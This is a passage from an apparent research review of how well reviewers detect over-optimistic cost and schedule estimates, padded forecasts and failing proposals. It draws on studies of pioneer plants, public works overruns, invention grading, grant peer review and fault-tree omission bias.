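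Jørgensen's slides *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)* describe an ongoing analysis of the vWorker data. It suggested that CVs, earlier clients' ratings, written proposals and multiple-choice skill tests were typically not enough to show whether a low price came from high productivity, over-optimism or lack of skill. Large, realistic tests and "trialsourcing", in which a bidder first delivers a small part of the system, seemed to reduce the risk. The slides give no figures for this, so the result is preliminary.

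It does fit another pattern in the vWorker records. When a project had only one bidder, the client had worked with that bidder before in 76% of cases, and 7% of the projects failed. When there were several bidders, the client had worked with the chosen one before in 11% of cases, and 28% of the projects failed. Clients may have learned from experience whom to trust, though they may also have gone back to the same provider for easier jobs.

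Buyers can also cause the optimism they then have to detect. In another study, Jørgensen asked 30 outsourcing companies to price both a full and a reduced version of the same project. Companies that started with the full version bid 27% less for the reduced version than companies that started with the reduced version. A client who negotiates by trimming features might therefore get a lower price for the same work. Jørgensen recommends comparing each bid with the average bid or an independent estimate, and asking for a convincing reason if the bid is much lower. He warns that an overly optimistic independent estimate may be worse than none.

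### Independent estimates and pioneer plants

For an independent cost estimate, people outside the project team work out the cost themselves. In the US Department of Defense, the Cost Analysis Improvement Group long did this for major weapon programmes, and the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation does it now. In NASA's decadal surveys, where scientists rank future missions, independent reviewers also estimate the cost of leading proposals.

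If a cost review office's estimates are closer to the final cost on average than the planners' are, the office is less biased, but not necessarily better at telling which estimates are too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, point out that adding the same percentage to every project's cost leaves the projects' ranking unchanged. A uniform increase helps in planning the total budget, but to improve the choice of projects, the reviewer must be able to sort them into classes whose average errors are known.

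In a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) looked for features that could separate cost estimates that are too low from realistic ones. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, they collected 106 estimates for 40 plants that chemical, oil and mineral companies had built in North America. Most of the plants were "pioneer" plants, the first to use some technology commercially. The table divides the estimates into five classes, from rough figures made during research to detailed ones made when the engineering was complete.

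| Class of estimate | Number of estimates | Error that estimators conventionally expected | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 7 | ±40% | 49% | 23 points |
| 1 | 18 | ±30% | 62% | 23 points |
| 2 | 30 | ±20% | 78% | 15 points |
| 3 | 27 | ±10% | 83% | 12 points |
| 4 (latest) | 24 | ±5% | 93% | 8 points |

These figures already allow for inflation, changes in what the plant would produce, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Together, such outside events explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, although people in the industry often blamed them for overruns. Most of the rest came from needs that emerged as the design progressed, such as an extra clean-up step or a vessel made of a more expensive alloy, which estimators could not price because nobody knew about them yet.

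Doubling the earliest estimates would have removed nearly all their average bias, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean would still have run from about 52% to 144% of the actual cost. To narrow that range, a reviewer would have needed to know which plants were likely to go furthest over budget.

The share of a plant's cost spent on technology unproven in commercial use was the best single predictor among the measures of new technology. Its correlation with the ratio of estimated to actual cost was −.53, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation. The number of new process steps was a slightly weaker predictor, at −.44, and whether the company was new to the technology had almost no predictive value, at −.17. Trouble with corrosion or a build-up of impurities during early development was also a warning sign that an estimate was too low.

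Merrow and colleagues concluded that three things explained most of the variation: how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how fully the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. A reviewer could learn all three long before construction. The researchers turned the results into equations, and Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explains how to apply them to a new plant.

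The amount of detail in an estimate was a poor substitute for this information. Merrow and colleagues noted that when a plant's design is highly uncertain, a painstaking estimate is no more reliable than a quick one, but managers may mistake it for a firm figure. A detailed budget can therefore make a reviewer more confident even when the forecast is no more accurate.

The equations would probably do less well on new projects than on the ones used to fit them, and several estimates for the same plant are not independent tests. But *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) gives the main factors some outside support. It had already linked estimation errors in several types of system to how well planners had defined the system, how much they later changed it and how innovative it was. The equations are the best evidence in this section that a reviewer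 can do more than raise every budget, but they are a statistical model, not the judgment of human reviewers.

### Error, deception or selection

A cost reviewer also has to consider why a budget is too low, since a lying planner will not volunteer facts that would expose the lie. The reasons for low budgets are most disputed in public works. *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the forecasts made when the decision to build was taken, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

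Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that lying explains these figures better than error does. They say that if the mistakes were honest, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. Forecasters should also learn from their mistakes, yet the overruns were as large in recent projects as in projects 70 years earlier. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on American transit projects, and many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that none of this is final proof.

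One objection is that comparing final costs with early estimates is unfair, because early estimates are always rough and projects change afterwards. For example, a railway may gain safer crossings during construction that were not in the original estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that officials base their decision on the early estimate. They also say that some planners deliberately leave out safety or environmental features, then add them once the project is under way.

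Eliasson and Fosgerau argue that honest mistakes would balance out across all proposed projects, but not necessarily across those officials choose, which are the only ones whose final costs researchers see. If a low estimate makes approval more likely, the approved projects will overrun on average even when estimates for the whole pool are unbiased. This is the same winner's curse that arises when buyers choose among rival bidders.

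Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be using 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden, treating their listed costs and benefits as true. They added random errors and picked the 100 proposals with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a spread of 0.3, the costs of the chosen projects exceeded their forecasts by about 15% on average. With a spread of 0.5, the overrun was around 30%, close to the average that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Approving a smaller share of proposals increased overruns, which reached almost 40% with a spread of 0.4 and only one proposal in ten approved.

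Choosing the project with the lowest estimate can also make overruns as frequent as Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, even when the estimates are unbiased. If officials choose this way among three projects that would really cost the same, the chosen estimate is too low unless all three are too high. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability that all three are too high is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chosen project overruns 87.5% of the time.

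The lack of improvement over 70 years is weak evidence of lying for the same reason, because selection keeps producing overruns as long as estimates are uncertain. The difference between railways and roads is also inconclusive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that road planners have less reason to lie because governments often fund roads by formula rather than by competition, but less competition would also weaken the effect of selection. Wachs's interviews are stronger evidence, though they covered few projects, because planners admitted to changing the numbers, which selection cannot explain. Eliasson and Fosgerau claim only that overruns do not prove deception, and do not deny that it happens.

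If planners are honestly mistaken, their documents reflect what they believe, and a reviewer's questions about them may reveal missing costs. Planners who are deceiving choose what the documents show, so the reviewer needs information from other sources. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors.

If overruns result from how reviewers select projects, requiring a better forecast for approval makes the average overrun larger. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that the approved projects are still better on average than they would be under a looser standard. A reviewer can therefore choose well even if most of the chosen projects go over budget.

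### Padded schedules

A planner can also pad an estimate, deliberately adding more time or money than they believe the work needs, usually to avoid blame for finishing late. Padding is hard to detect even afterwards, because the planner can slow down and finish exactly on schedule.

In *Hidden inefficiency*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2020) produced this behaviour in a laboratory. They asked 116 people to estimate how long they would take to tick every S in five tables of Ss and 5s, and then had them do it. Everyone did three rounds with a clock available on the screen. In some rounds, people could earn 20 Australian dollars for an accurate estimate, less 10 cents for each second of error. In others, they also earned more for working faster.

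On a task that took between five and six minutes, people paid only for accuracy gave estimates 51 seconds higher and took 24 seconds longer than people who could also earn a speed bonus. Their estimates were no more accurate. They left much of the delay until the end. In the last round, they spent an average of 99 seconds on the final table, compared with 61 seconds on each of the earlier ones. People who could earn the speed bonus also slowed down at the end, but less, taking 80 seconds on the final table and 58 on each of the others.

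In the second and third rounds, the typical estimate was off by only 14 seconds. An outsider who compared those forecasts with the outcomes would have judged them excellent. A late finish reveals that a plan was too optimistic, but a project with a padded schedule finishes on time, so the reviewer who approved it has no reason to become more suspicious.

Customers look for padding, but not always for reliable signs of it. For *Buying time in software development* (2021), Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues observed estimation meetings at a Brazilian software company and interviewed 12 professionals from five companies. One developer said that if he thought a job would take one day, he would say three. Team leaders added more days, sometimes without telling the developers.

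One team leader noticed that the customer suspected padding when a deadline was a round number, such as 10, 20 or 30 days, so if the developers said 15 days, the leader would tell the customer 17. Another leader found that the customer stopped arguing when given a separate deadline for each part of a task. In both cases the customer was responding to how the forecast was presented.

Padding can also make a forecast more realistic. Some of the added time was a reserve for risks such as unfamiliar code or an inexperienced colleague. Leaders also padded one task to gain time for another whose deadline they could not extend. A customer who cut the padded task to the time it actually required would have removed the time the other task needed.

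Pressure from customers could shorten honest estimates too. In one meeting that Matsubara and colleagues observed, the estimates for a task added up to nine days, and the team leader doubted he could defend that to the customer. The tester then cut his own estimate by a day, although nobody had found an easier way to do the work, and the leader said he could defend eight. A customer who objects to every long forecast may remove some padding, but may also turn a realistic forecast into an optimistic one.

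## Are experts better at spotting proposals that will fail than proposals that will succeed?

Experts are usually right when they predict that a proposal will fail and often wrong when they predict that it will succeed. But most proposals fail, so this pattern can arise even if experts recognise failures and successes equally well. To test whether experts are better at spotting failures, researchers need the outcomes of proposals that experts advised against as well as those they favoured. Buyers rarely learn what a rejected bidder would have delivered, but a Canadian service that graded inventions left records of outcomes for both groups.

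### The Canadian Inventor's Assistance Program

The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, launched the Inventor's Assistance Program in 1976 and had evaluated more than 13,000 ideas by 2000. An inventor paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995) and sent a questionnaire and a description of the idea, with supporting documents such as patent applications, sketches and test reports. An analyst, typically an engineer, compared the idea with similar ones in a library of past reviews and avoided personal contact with the inventor.

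The analyst then rated the idea on 37 points, including technical soundness, production cost, competition and expected profit. Each rating was "very good", "moderate" or "a critical flaw". The analyst chose an overall grade from A to E by intuition, with no formula for combining the ratings, and presented it to colleagues, who agreed on a final grade. The work took five to seven hours per idea.

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared these grades with the outcomes. Researchers had phoned the inventors and asked whether they had ever started selling their idea or an improved version of it.

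| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
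| All ideas | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the earlier period, the chance of reaching the market fell with each step down in grade. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return also fell, from +26% for grades A and B together to −13% for C and −29% for D.

Åstebro and Koehler counted A, B and C as predictions of success, and D and E as predictions of failure. For the earlier period, this gives the following totals.

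| | Reached the market | Did not reach the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable grade (A, B or C)** | 45 | 103 |
| **Unfavourable grade (D or E)** | 15 | 396 |

The analysts gave favourable grades to 75% of the ideas that sold and unfavourable grades to 79% of those that did not, so they were about equally good at recognising successes and failures. In spotting failures, their false alarms were the 25% of successes they rejected, and their misses were the 21% of failures they graded favourably.

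Inventors had more reason to trust an unfavourable grade than a favourable one. Unfavourable grades were right for 396 of 411 ideas (96%), and favourable grades for 45 of 148 (30%).

### How a low success rate creates the asymmetry

Both sets of percentages describe the same 559 verdicts, and they are linked by the base rate, the share of all ideas that succeed (here 60 of 559, or 11%).

Before anyone graded an idea, the odds that it would sell were 60 to 499, or 0.12 to 1. A favourable grade was 3.63 times as common among ideas that sold as among those that did not, so it raised the odds to 0.12 × 3.63 = 0.44 to 1, a 30% chance. An unfavourable grade was 3.17 times as common among ideas that failed as among those that sold, so it raised the odds of failure from 8.3 to 1 to about 26 to 1, a 96% chance. A favourable grade was slightly stronger evidence than an unfavourable one, but so few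 ideas sold that an idea with a favourable grade was still more likely to fail.

The next table keeps the analysts' skill the same and changes only the base rate.

| Share of proposals that succeed | "This will succeed" is right | "This will fail" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% |
| 11% | 30% | 96% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% | 26% |

If half of the ideas had succeeded, predictions of success and predictions of failure would have been about equally reliable. If 90% had succeeded, predictions of success would have been more reliable, and most predictions of failure would have been wrong. A critic who is usually right when predicting that an invention will fail might therefore do badly in a field where most projects succeed.

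Overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill here, as it was for the thesis students' forecasts. The analysts judged 79% of the ideas correctly, but someone who predicted that every idea would fail would have judged 89% correctly.

### Could the analysts confirm a success?

In the earlier period, the analysts could sometimes identify a likely success with fair confidence. Of the 28 ideas they gave an A, 20 reached the market. Only 8 of the 499 failures received an A, but the standard was so strict that 40 of the 60 successes also received lower grades. This is evidence that experts can sometimes confirm a good proposal, though reaching the market is a lower bar than making money or meeting a forecast.

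The result did not hold in the later period. The analysts gave only two ideas an A, neither of which sold, and gave 83% of ideas a D. They gave favourable grades to 14 of the 40 ideas that sold (35%) and unfavourable grades to 363 of the 425 that did not (85%).

The analysts' ability to tell successes from failures fell sharply in the later period, although the overall share of correct verdicts rose slightly, to 81%, and Åstebro and Koehler describe the later forecasts as still accurate. The share of successes the analysts favoured and the share of failures they rejected added up to 154% in the earlier period and 120% in the later one. Random grades would have given a total of about 100%. In the later period, 93% of the ideas that received an unfavourable grade failed, compared with 91% of all ideas.

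The analysts' method made rejection easier than approval. If they found a critical flaw, they usually gave the idea a D or an E, however good the rest of it was. If they found few or none, they weighed the ratings against each other. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (2006), Astebro and Elhedhli imitated this procedure with a model that counted good and bad ratings separately. The model correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes for ideas from a later period. Predicting failure every time could do as well or better, because about nine in ten ideas failed in each of the two periods above.

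Åstebro and Koehler also concluded that the analysts' judgements were too optimistic and too extreme. The analysts had never stated probabilities, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each idea was to get a favourable grade. They treated that figure as the analyst's estimate of the idea's chance of success. Ideas reached the market much less often than these figures implied.

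This conversion may be unfair to the analysts. A C meant that an idea was worth a limited effort, so an analyst could give one without thinking the idea would probably sell. By the time the researchers first presented data on success rates to the programme in 1997, the senior analyst had already said that the programme expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed. But an inventor who took a C as a prediction of success would have been too hopeful, so the warning about calibration still applies to anyone reading the grades.

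### Start-ups and business plans

The Canadian inventors knew their grades, which might have influenced how hard they worked. The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoids most of this problem. It sends volunteer mentors, mainly experienced founders and executives, a short summary of each new business idea. A staff member writes the summaries in a consistent, positive tone and includes little about the founders. Each mentor says whether they would like to work with the venture before meeting anyone involved.

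Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, rated 652 ventures that joined a mentoring program between 2005 and 2012 by how many mentors were interested in each. The founders never learned this number. On average, about 6 of 144 mentors expressed interest, and 22.4% of the ventures eventually made regular sales. Mentor interest one standard deviation higher went with a 3.8-percentage-point higher chance of regular sales, which would raise a typical venture's chance from about 22% to 26%. Even a venture that attracted unusually strong interest would therefore probably not reach regular sales.

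The mentors' interest predicted sales for ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not for consumer web or business software companies. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), found the same difference among 537 ventures in high-growth industries. This may be because a medical device depends heavily on a technology that the summary can describe, whereas a web company may change its product several times and never sell the one in its summary.

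Mentors with little or no experience in a venture's industry accounted for much of the predictive power. Only a small proportion of mentors had experience in any given venture's industry, so this doesn't mean that industry knowledge is a handicap. Scott and colleagues suggest that the predictions worked because they combined many different opinions.

The MIT data measure how well mentors distinguished ventures that would succeed from those that would fail, but can't show whether they were better at spotting the failures. Mentors expressed interest in fewer than 5% of the ventures they saw, and those who didn't volunteer weren't necessarily predicting failure, since they may have been busy or preferred another topic.

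Investors' verdicts are more explicit, but one study suggests they can be much less accurate than the Canadian analysts'. Åstebro and Koehler report that Zacharakis and Meyer (2000) asked 51 experienced venture capitalists to predict the outcomes of early-stage projects. The investors' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 40%, while a simple model that weighted each piece of information equally reached 60%.

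Venture capitalists may also pay little attention to the written plan. Kirsch, Goldfarb and Gera (2009), in *Form or Substance*, examined 722 funding requests to one American firm. Whether a request included a business plan, and what the plan contained, was only weakly related to whether the firm invested. The researchers reasoned that if investors learned a fact from the plan, requests that included it should do better than those that left it out. They did not find this pattern for the facts that seemed to matter, so they concluded that the investors had learned those facts some other way.

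This evidence is about investors' decisions, so the plans might still have contained useful clues about which companies would succeed. The companies were also dot-coms from the boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to a release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2009). Investors in a calmer market might read plans more carefully.

### Do reviewers agree more on rejection?

If flaws are easier to recognise than merit, reviewers should agree more often about which papers to reject than about which to accept. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993, a reprint of a 1991 article) appears to confirm this for journal manuscripts. Depending on the set of manuscripts, the second reviewer agreed in 44% to 66% of cases when one reviewer favoured a manuscript, and in 70% to 78% when one reviewer was against it.

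The base rate can produce this difference too. Suppose two reviewers each reject a share *p* of manuscripts, and their agreement beyond chance is *R*, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If the first reviewer rejects a manuscript, the second also rejects it with probability *p* + *R*(1 − *p*). If the first accepts it, the second also accepts it with probability (1 − *p*) + *Rp*.

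In an invented example, two reviewers each reject 65% of manuscripts, with an *R* of .25. They then agree on 74% of rejections and 51% of acceptances, and both figures fall within Cicchetti's ranges. Yet their agreement beyond chance is the same for both verdicts, as it must be when there are only two verdicts and the reviewers are equally strict. The higher raw agreement on rejection is therefore not evidence that reviewers are especially good at recognising bad work.

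Agreement between reviewers beyond chance is also low overall. Cicchetti reports values from .18 to .37 for grant proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Even high agreement would not prove that reviewers were right, because they could share a mistaken preference. To test accuracy, researchers have to compare the reviews with later results.

### Do review scores predict research output?

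The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives many grant applications a percentile score, where lower is better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores tended to have more publications and citations. A score about 10 points worse went with roughly 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar track records whom the same committee had reviewed in the same year. The reviewers' scores therefore helped predict citations beyond what an applicant's CV already showed.

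Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more negative conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, picking the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

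Part of the disagreement comes from range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when a study covers only a narrow range of one variable. If the correlation among all applications is *r*, and the standard deviation of scores in the selected group is *u* times that of all applications, the correlation in the selected group is *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). This assumes that the relation between the two variables is a straight line with even scatter around it.

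Suppose a measure of merit follows a bell curve and correlates at .50 with later output. If a study includes only the top 20% of applications on that measure, the ratio of their standard deviation in merit to that of all applications (*u*) is about 0.47, and the correlation falls to .26. Reviewers who can separate strong applications from weak ones may therefore seem to predict output poorly when researchers test them only on strong ones.

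Range restriction may not fully explain the weak correlation, about .09, that Fang and colleagues found. Under the same assumptions, the correlation among all applications would be about .19, which is still weak. This correction is rough because citations are very unevenly distributed and do not follow a bell curve.

A weak correlation can still go with a sizeable average difference. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each one-point improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point improvement would go with about 96 more. The typical grant had around 128. This helps reconcile the two analyses, because grants with better scores got more citations on average, but grants with the same score varied so much that the score was a poor predictor for any one grant.

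Some of that average difference may also be unrelated to reviewers' judgment. Fang and colleagues point out that newer papers tend to receive more citations, and that newer grants tend to have better scores because the NIH has become more selective. The earlier analysis accounted for this by comparing grants from the same year, and still found a relationship.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications, and the NIH could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery in one of its grant programmes. The proposal depends on whether reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. Fang and colleagues say people generally agree that they can, but neither analysis tests this, because both cover only grants that the NIH funded.

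### Rejected proposals that nobody tries

The main weakness of all this evidence is that people often abandon the proposals that experts reject. If nobody attempts a good proposal, its rejection looks correct or the proposal is missing from the data. This makes experts seem better at spotting failures than they are.

This problem affects the Canadian programme less than most, because inventors were free to ignore the advice. The 15 false alarms in the earlier period are on record only because inventors went ahead despite a D or an E. Other inventors may have given up on ideas that would have sold. If that were true of 10% of the 396 apparent correct rejections, there would have been about 40 more potential successes. The analysts would then have recognised 45% of successes (45 of 100) instead of 75% (45 of 60).

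Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis by Åstebro and Chen (2004), which found that inventors' efforts depended mostly on the quality of their ideas and fairly little on the advice. This makes a large number of hidden successes less likely. But nobody can directly observe the quality of an untested idea, so the analysis had to estimate it statistically.

The MIT study removes the effect of advice by keeping the ratings secret, but it can't show how ideas that founders dropped for their own reasons would have done. Fewer than half of the ventures ever had a full-time founder. Among those that did, mentor interest still predicted sales, so the mentors weren't only predicting who would give up.

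Grant agencies sometimes fund applications that miss the usual cut-off, which gives some indication of how rejected proposals would have performed. According to a government report that Fang and colleagues cite, these exceptions made up 13% of the NIH's main research grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. However, officials chose which applications to fund this way, and many received smaller budgets, so their results may differ from those of rejected applications in general. An agency could fund a random sample of rejected proposals to measure more fairly how often reviewers turn down work that would have succeeded.

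## Do people notice what a plan leaves out?

People who read an incomplete list usually underestimate how much is missing from it. Professionals make the same mistake in their own field, though mechanics seem to have made it less than students did in the best-known experiment. Most of this evidence is about missing causes of failure, which differ somewhat from missing steps in a plan.

The grades and scores in the last section rate whole proposals, so they can't show whether an expert noticed a particular gap. A 1978 experiment could test this because the researchers had created the gaps themselves.

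### The car that would not start

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. The failure is at the top of the diagram, the main kinds of cause branch off below it, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. The battery branch, for example, included a weak battery, which divided into cold weather and lights left on. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

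The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a "pruned" tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. The researchers warned every group that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Each student then imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many each category caused, making sure the answers added up to 100.

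Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to the catch-all. If students who saw the tree without the first three branches had allowed fully for what was missing, they would have given the catch-all the total of all four, 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three researchers, gives the figures for both groups.

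| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Catch-all in the full tree | Catch-all expected if people ignored the gap | Catch-all in the pruned tree | Catch-all expected if people allowed fully for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

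The second column of figures is calculated from the full-tree answers. Because the shares must add up to 100%, removing some branches raises the shares of the others even if nobody notices the gap. In the first pruned tree, the remaining branches had 61.1% of the original total, so scaling them up to 100% raises the catch-all from 7.8% to 12.8%. The students gave it 14.0%, so they answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. The same scaling gives exactly their figure for the battery, 43.2%.

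Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow fully for the gap, while the students made about 4%. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but even the mechanics gave the catch-all less than half of what they should have.

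"Should" here means consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree. Seeing the full tree may have led them to assign too many breakdowns to its named branches, and nobody counted real breakdowns to check. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on which causes the diagram includes, but not which group was closer to the truth.

A second study found the same insensitivity. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree, which left out some causes of failure, thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. If project reviewers react the same way, a plan that lists few risks will look safer to them than one that lists many.

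Fischhoff and colleagues also asked people to consider how complete the tree was and what proportion of the causes it left out. This raised the catch-all share, but it stayed well below the level that the full tree implied. Adding more detail to the branches had little effect, but splitting one branch into two made people give its causes more weight in total.

Mechanics repair cars, but they may seldom think about how often each fault occurs among all drivers. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) had hospitality managers judge the possible causes of a restaurant's failure. Like the mechanics, the managers gave the catch-all category too little probability to cover the causes left off the list.

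### Forgetting, sorting or trusting

A small catch-all could mean that people forgot the missing causes, but it could have other explanations, and the right one matters for helping reviewers do better. Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994).

The first is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver who reads about batteries and fuel pumps thinks of those, and a fault in the ignition switch seems rare because nothing has brought it to mind. Slovic and colleagues mention that people who manage property on flood plains similarly tend to treat the largest recent flood as the largest they need to worry about.

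People might instead think of a missing cause but count it under one of the branches they can see, because it is ambiguous where the cause belongs. Without an ignition branch, a reader could reasonably put a worn spark plug under the "other engine problems" branch. The catch-all would then stay small even though the reader had forgotten nothing.

The last explanation is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and listed every important cause, so anything unlisted must be rare. This is often sensible. For example, someone reading a construction plan from an experienced firm has some reason to think the firm included the foundations.

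To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied what they told people about where the tree came from, which should change their answers if trust is the reason. In separate tasks, people listed causes of the fault, to show which ones came to mind, and sorted causes into branches, to show which ones they placed differently from the tree's designer. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the designer could not draw clear lines between branches. Credibility explained none of the shortfall in the catch-all branch, although people had definite expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

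The students' answers in the original experiment also give little support to the ambiguity explanation. If the students had been assigning the missing starting and ignition faults to the most similar branch, the vague "other engine problems" should have grown most. It grew by about half, from 7.6% to 11.6%, slightly less in proportion than the battery did. The mechanics' answers are less clear. The share they gave the fuel system more than doubled, from 9.6% to about 23%, while the battery's rose only from 41% to 48%. Some mechanics may have counted ignition faults as fuel faults, or the groups may have been too small to give steady averages.

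Telling reviewers to be suspicious of the planner would have been an easy fix if trust had been the cause, but it helps much less when the cause is availability. A reviewer can distrust every line of a proposal and still not think of a permit that nobody mentioned. This fits the observers of the student assignments, who doubted planners in general but couldn't say which ones would be late.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer another explanation, which doesn't require people to forget anything. They argue that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so the catch-all would rise after pruning even if people had no idea what was missing. This habit would also explain why a branch gets a larger total share when it is split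 in two. It doesn't easily explain why mechanics gave the catch-all more than students did, since both groups divided 100 delays among the same four categories. The mechanics' other answers were also not particularly even, since they attributed nearly half of all failures to the battery.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994) brought these results under a general rule in *Support Theory*. Their starting point is that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that *A* and not *B* is true is

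*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Now suppose that *A* can happen in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, which cannot both occur. The central claim of the theory is

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) = *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

People see at least as much support for an event when its description names the ways it can happen as when it does not. Naming a possibility can remind people of it, or make it seem more important if they had already thought of it.

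Suppose a reviewer's support for "the project will finish on time" is 6, and for "the project will finish late" it is 4. The reviewer puts the chance of delay at 4/10, or 40%. A colleague then rewrites the second description as "late because of a supplier, late because of staff shortages, or late for some other reason". If these three get support of 3, 2 and 2, the total support for delay is 7, and the judged chance of delay rises to 7/13, or 54%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the project.

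Deleting an item from the list has the opposite effect. If the list leaves out staff shortages, "some other reason" has to cover them too, so its support should rise from 2 to 4. Under the theory, it can rise by less. If it reaches only 2.5, the judged chance of delay drops to 5.5/11.5, or 48%. In the pruned fault tree, the catch-all's rise fell even further short of what it should have been.

The rule has exceptions. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* that naming unusual examples of an event can make people judge it less likely than if no examples were named. A list of far-fetched risks could therefore make a project look safer than a general warning that things may go wrong, because it draws readers' attention away from likely problems such as late deliveries.

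Support theory also doesn't establish which description gives the more accurate answer. If 30% of such projects finish late, the reviewer in the example was too pessimistic before seeing the list and became more so afterwards. Slovic and colleagues describe scientists who regretted having raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), because public discussion made the dangers seem much larger than the evidence did. Spelling out the ways a project can fail is a common remedy for over-optimism, but it can make people too pessimistic.

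### Gaps in people's own lists

In the fault-tree experiments, participants were given a diagram that somebody else had drawn, but reviewers often have to make their own list, for example of everything a new factory would need, and compare the plan with it. This would be a good check if people knew when their own lists were incomplete.

In *Hypothesis Generation in an Automobile Malfunction Inference Task* (1982), Mehle asked experienced and inexperienced people to suggest faults that might explain a car's symptoms. Both groups left out a good deal and were too confident that their lists included the true fault. This result removes two of the doubts about the fault tree, because people were judging lists they had made themselves, so they weren't trusting another author or fitting their ideas into someone else's categories.

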